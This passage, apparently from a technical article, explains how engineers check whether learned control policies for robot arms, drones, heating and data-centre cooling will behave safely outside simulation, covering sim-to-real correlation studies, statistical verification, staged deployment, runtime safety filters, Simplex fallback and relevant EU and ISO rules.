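Li and colleagues introduced MMRV together with SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for robot arms. The policies were trained on real recordings and then tested in simulation, the reverse of training in simulation for real use, but the prediction problem is the same. The researchers fitted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping to recorded movements, placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and matched the colours of the objects and the arm. For six policies on three tasks, the average Pearson correlation was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. Ranking the policies by their prediction error on recorded data, a common shortcut, gave a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

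SIMPLER also predicted a weakness before anyone had looked for it on the real robot. In simulation, one policy failed every time when the arm had the wrong colours, while another failed much less often. Li and colleagues then covered the real arm in gift wrap and found the same difference.

These results did not hold for the five newer policies tested in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). The policies turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. SIMPLER's average rank correlation with their real results was only 0.40. A newer simulator, REALM, reached 0.70, and 0.875 after the policies had trained briefly on its data. The real ranking was uncertain, since each policy had only five real trials per task and type of disturbance. Still, a simulator that ranked one generation of policies well evidently needs to be checked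 again for the next.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed *PolaRiS*, a successor to SIMPLER that builds a simulated scene from a video scan of the real one, which takes a person less than 20 minutes. They tested four policies in six pairs of real and simulated scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy in each pair. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated performance averaged 0.9 and was at least 0.81 in every scene. With only four policies, a correlation of 0.9 or more would arise by chance about one time in 20, so the consistency across scenes is more convincing than the correlation in any single scene. Nearly all the policies scored 90 to 95% on Libero, an older simulated benchmark, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

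The policies first had to train briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training the correlation was too low to rank them, and too much of it lowered the correlation again. Jain and colleagues say that PolaRiS doesn't replace real tests, particularly for soft objects and complex contact. *X2Real* (2026) found a similar limit in another simulator, where the correlation for success was 0.96 on general handling tasks, but the simulated policies did worse on tasks that need precision.

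Predicting success is also easier than predicting harm. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave robot arms household tasks with separate safety rules, such as not knocking over nearby objects. They compared three policies in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs per policy in each setting. Across the 12 pairs of simulated and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 for completing the task but only 0.09 for breaking a safety rule. The simulator reproduced the kinds of accident that happened on the real robot, but not how often they happened. Part of the mismatch may have arisen because software judged the simulated runs while a person judged the real ones, and because the scenes matched only approximately.

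Paired trials are harder to arrange for a building or a power plant, where a fair comparison of even two controllers can take months. With two controllers, the engineer learns only whether the simulator ranked them correctly, and a random guess would be right half the time. The simulator for the industrial heating network ranked them incorrectly, as the learned controller did better in simulation but worse on the real plant.

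### What 300 trials without a failure show

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, it completes $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
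| 24 | 12% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows match robots described earlier. Dai and colleagues' two-legged robot succeeded in all five trials on an oiled surface, and Tao and colleagues' cable-handling robot succeeded in all 24 trials with one clip. These results are good, but so few trials can't show that failures are rare. Even after 300 perfect trials, a robot that repeats the task 1,000 times a day might fail ten times a day.

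The formula also holds only if the trials resemble future use. Testing a heating controller on 300 mild days gives almost no evidence of how it behaves at −15 °C. If the dangerous event is a cold spell that comes once a winter, each winter counts as roughly one trial. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would then take 300 winters in one house, or one winter in 300 similar houses, provided the houses don't all face the same cold spell.

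Running that many trials is practical in simulation, but they measure the failure rate in the simulator. Peng and colleagues' result suggests this may be a poor guide to the real-world rate.

### Statistical verification

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds this kind of test into training. The method trains a policy on a small set of scenarios, each made up of a starting state drawn uniformly at random from a chosen region and a sequence of random disturbances. It then tests the policy on new random scenarios. If the policy breaks a safety limit or falls short of a required score, the method adds the failed scenario to the training set and resumes training. If the policy passes, the method enlarges the region and repeats the process.

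They set both the error and the confidence parameter to 1%, so the final policy is guaranteed, with at least 99% confidence, to fail in at most 1% of scenarios drawn from the final region. In the simplest version of such a test, 459 scenarios without a failure are enough, because $0.99^{459}$ is just under 0.01.

The guarantee covers a fixed number of time steps, the chosen distribution of starting states and disturbances, and the simulator's physics, so it doesn't cover a real robot whose motors are weaker than the simulated ones. Testing many policies can also weaken the guarantee. If an engineer tests 20 unsafe policies, each with a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. A stricter threshold for each test would correct for this.

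Curcio and colleagues tried the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a four-rotor drone. The verified regions were 6 and 224 times as large, respectively, as those for which a conventional mathematical method could certify a simple linear controller. The drone's figure is larger because its state has 12 dimensions and the cart's has four. In both cases the region was on average about 57% wider in each dimension. Policies from standard reinforcement learning all failed the verification, with violation rates between about 3% and 54%.

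On the real drone, the verified policies coped with the wind from a powerful fan. The linear controller failed despite its mathematical certificate, because the certificate assumed a model that didn't match the drone. Curcio and colleagues leave it to future work to link statistical verification more closely to real-world guarantees.

### From a second simulator to the real system

Engineers can find many of the remaining faults by giving a policy access to the real system in stages. The easiest stage is a test in a different simulator. Curcio and colleagues tested their drone policies in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up. Two policies from the first stage of training, verified for the small starting region, failed to complete the course in Gazebo. However, the linear controller did about as well there as the fully trained policies, so the test did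 not reveal that this controller would later fail in the wind.

A second simulator helps only where its errors differ from the first one's. For the heated room, an engineer could use a model with separate wall temperatures and efficiency data taken directly from the manufacturer. This would expose the mistyped efficiency table, which would go undetected if the engineer copied it into the second model.

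The next stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, connects some of the real equipment to a simulation of the rest. For example, the house's real control computer could send its commands to a simulated room. This would reveal a wrong unit of measurement, a missed deadline or a crash without making anyone cold. Jain and colleagues did the reverse, moving a real robot arm while the policy received simulated images. The test showed that most of their remaining prediction error came from the images rather than the physics.

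In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that plays video games by replacing the simulated parts of its setup one at a time. They first gave the policy a camera's view of the screen instead of the exact image from the game's software. They then moved the game to a separate computer and connected the policy to it through an electronic keyboard. In the usual simulator, the game waits until the policy has chosen an action, but on the separate computer it kept running, and the simulator-trained policy's performance collapsed. A control system has the same problem if its computer takes longer to respond than the simulator allows for.

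### Running beside the existing controller

In the next stage, often called shadow mode, a computer records the actions the policy would take in response to live measurements, while the existing controller keeps running the system. This reveals missing sensors, misplaced decimal points and implausible commands with almost no risk.

Shadow mode can't show the results of the policy's actions because the system doesn't carry them out. Suppose the policy would let a room cool to 19 °C and then heat it at full power. If the old thermostat holds the room at 20 °C, the room never reaches the temperature at which the policy would start heating, and the log shows the policy keeping the heat pump off. An engineer might think the policy was broken, or might never find out what it does at 19 °C. If the policy's observations include its previous action, the software also has to substitute the old controller's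 command, or the history won't match the room's behaviour.

Engineers can then give the policy limited control. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend starting robots at low speed and without aggressive manoeuvres, so that delays and modelling errors matter less. In a house, the policy might adjust the thermostat by at most 1 °C in either direction. As long as the thermostat works, the worst outcome is a room one degree too cold, or one that costs an extra €0.48 a day to heat. Engineers won't see faults that appear only outside the limit, so they have to widen it gradually and watch for new behaviour each time. They should decide before the trial what result would justify the next step, so that they are less tempted to excuse a disappointing one.

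### Monitoring for unfamiliar observations

During all these stages, and afterwards, software can check whether the policy is still in familiar conditions. Checking each sensor against its normal range isn't enough. A room at 17 °C and a heat pump at full power are both normal, but a room that stays at 17 °C for hours at full power suggests an open window. One common test measures how far an observation $o$ lies from the training average $\mu$:

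$$D^2 = (o-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (o-\mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the measurements vary and how they vary together, so $D$ is large for unusual combinations as well as unusual values. To detect the open window, $o$ has to include some history.

Another test compares each new measurement with the simulator's prediction. If the real room has a thermal resistance of 4 K/kW instead of 5, it will be 0.125 °C colder than predicted after one step at 20 °C. One such error might be sensor noise, but the same error 20 times in a row isn't. Neither test catches every fault. If a thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high, its measurements differ from the predictions by only 0.0125 °C per step, which most engineers wouldn't notice.

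### How a safety filter works

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and verification always leave some situations uncovered, and recommends adding protection that acts while the system runs. A safety filter provides this protection one action at a time. Suppose the heated room must never fall below 18 °C. It is now at 18.2 °C, and the policy wants to switch the heating off. The filter works in three steps:

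1. It predicts the result of the proposed action. With the heating off, the next temperature is 0.975 × 18.2 = 17.7 °C.
2. It compares the prediction with the limit. An action that keeps the room at 18 °C or above passes unchanged.
3. It replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which here is 2.04 kW of heat.

The filter sometimes has to look more than one step ahead. If the outdoor temperature drops to −15 °C, holding 18 °C takes 6.6 kW, but the heat pump delivers at most 6 kW. A room at 18 °C when the cold arrives will break the limit whatever the filter does. To stay within the limit for two hours, the room has to start at 18.7 °C or above. The filter therefore has to keep the room in states from which a safe sequence of actions still exists, and these are harder to calculate than a single temperature limit.

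Unlike constrained training, a filter can protect the room even if the policy is badly trained.

### Switching to a conventional controller

The other common arrangement is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In the heated room, the learned policy could run the heat pump while the temperature is above 19 °C. Below that, an ordinary thermostat takes over and heats the room to 19.5 °C before returning control to the policy. The gap between the two temperatures prevents constant switching.

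The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares the drawbacks of safety filters and Simplex. Safety filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the system runs, and can make the commands jump rapidly back and forth. Simplex avoids this, but it restricts the learned controller to states from which engineers have shown that the safe controller can recover. If they calculate these states cautiously, the monitor will often interrupt harmless behaviour.

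The paper's method reduces this problem by choosing among several safe controllers as conditions change. It kept a path-following robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and protected it from the errors of a controller trained by imitation. The tests progressed from equations to the Gazebo simulator to a physical robot. Introducing faults is particularly useful because a well-behaved policy may never trigger the protection, and a trial in which the protection never intervenes doesn't show that it works.

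A fallback controller also needs a safe action to take. A heat pump can return to thermostat control and a robot arm can usually stop, but a drone will fall if its motors stop.

### When the filter has the same wrong model

A filter's predictions depend on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the filter for the heated room uses the training simulator's thermal resistance of 5 K/kW, but the real value is 4. In steady weather the error does little harm because the filter measures the temperature at every step, and the room settles at 17.9 °C instead of 18. Before the two-hour cold spell, however, the filter calculates that 18.7 °C is a sufficient reserve. The real room ends the two hours at 16.5 °C, even with the heat pump at full power throughout. The filter accepts every action before the cold arrives, and by the time the error shows up in the measurements, no available action can prevent the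 violation.

A shared sensor is just as dangerous. If the only thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high, the policy, the filter and the fallback thermostat all respond to the wrong temperature. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that the same fault can affect duplicate components, and that backups with different algorithms or different kinds of sensor reduce this risk. A second thermometer with its own simple switch would protect the room against the sensor fault and most software faults, but protection against the cold spell would require a larger safety margin or a stronger heat pump.

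An engineer who builds a filter should therefore give it a range of plausible resistances and require every action to be safe for the worst of them. This wastes some energy on most days, for the same reason that training for the worst case did.

### A data centre with its digital twin as the safety check

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, combine several of these protections for data-centre cooling. Their design trains many policies in a digital twin and keeps them in a library. While the plant runs, the system repeats this cycle:

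1. It collects sensor data and updates the twin.
2. The policies in the library propose actions.
3. The twin simulates each proposal, and the system moves any unsafe one to the nearest safe action.
4. The system selects the best remaining action.
5. If required, a human expert approves it, changes it or falls back on a conservative policy.
6. The system sends the action to the plant.

The case study ran in a digital twin of a real data centre, although the abstract reports savings of up to 4.09% and describes case studies "on a real-world data center cooling system". In the twin, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and kept temperature and humidity within their limits throughout. The same twin was used to train the policies, help select the best one and produce the results, so the experiment couldn't reveal an error in the twin.

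The twin was fairly accurate on historical data, with an average error of 1.86% for the cooling plant's total power, but that is nearly half the saving. The winning policy reduced fan power by moving less air. It also used colder water than the old rules, which reduced pump power but increased the simulated chillers' power. If the twin underestimates that increase in conditions that the old rules seldom produced, part or all of the saving could disappear.

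Zhang and colleagues argue that the twin will become more accurate as new data arrive. This is likely for actions the plant carries out, but wrongly rejected actions produce no data, which is the lock-in problem Parikh and colleagues describe. The human expert is the only check in the cycle that doesn't depend entirely on the twin, and even the expert reviews the twin's simulated results. A stronger test would put a known error into the twin and measure how many unsafe actions still reach a separate, more accurate simulation of the plant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design still needs validation in real data centres.

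### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, keep logs, and enable people to oversee and stop it. The provider must also test it against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or how much of the evidence may come from simulation.

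It is also unclear which learned controllers count as safety components. The Act's introduction gives as examples systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in data centres. A policy that only saves cooling energy may fall outside this category, while a learned safety filter for the same plant may fall inside it. A single house's heat pump is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this category. Providers should check the text in force before relying on either date.

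The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that have "self-evolving behaviour" and perform a safety function. Machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The regulation does not make clear whether a policy that learned in a simulator and no longer changes is "self-evolving". A manufacturer can avoid much of this difficulty by using conventional equipment for the safety functions.

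The robot safety standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025, supports the same division. It covers industrial robots and the workplaces built around them, and sets requirements for functions such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force. A learned policy can choose the movements as long as these functions work independently of it. The standard is voluntary, although manufacturers commonly use it to show that they meet legal requirements. It includes no reliability test for learned policies, and it doesn't cover household robots. Its protective stops suit an arm bolted to the floor better than a walking humanoid, which may fall on somebody if its motors lose power.
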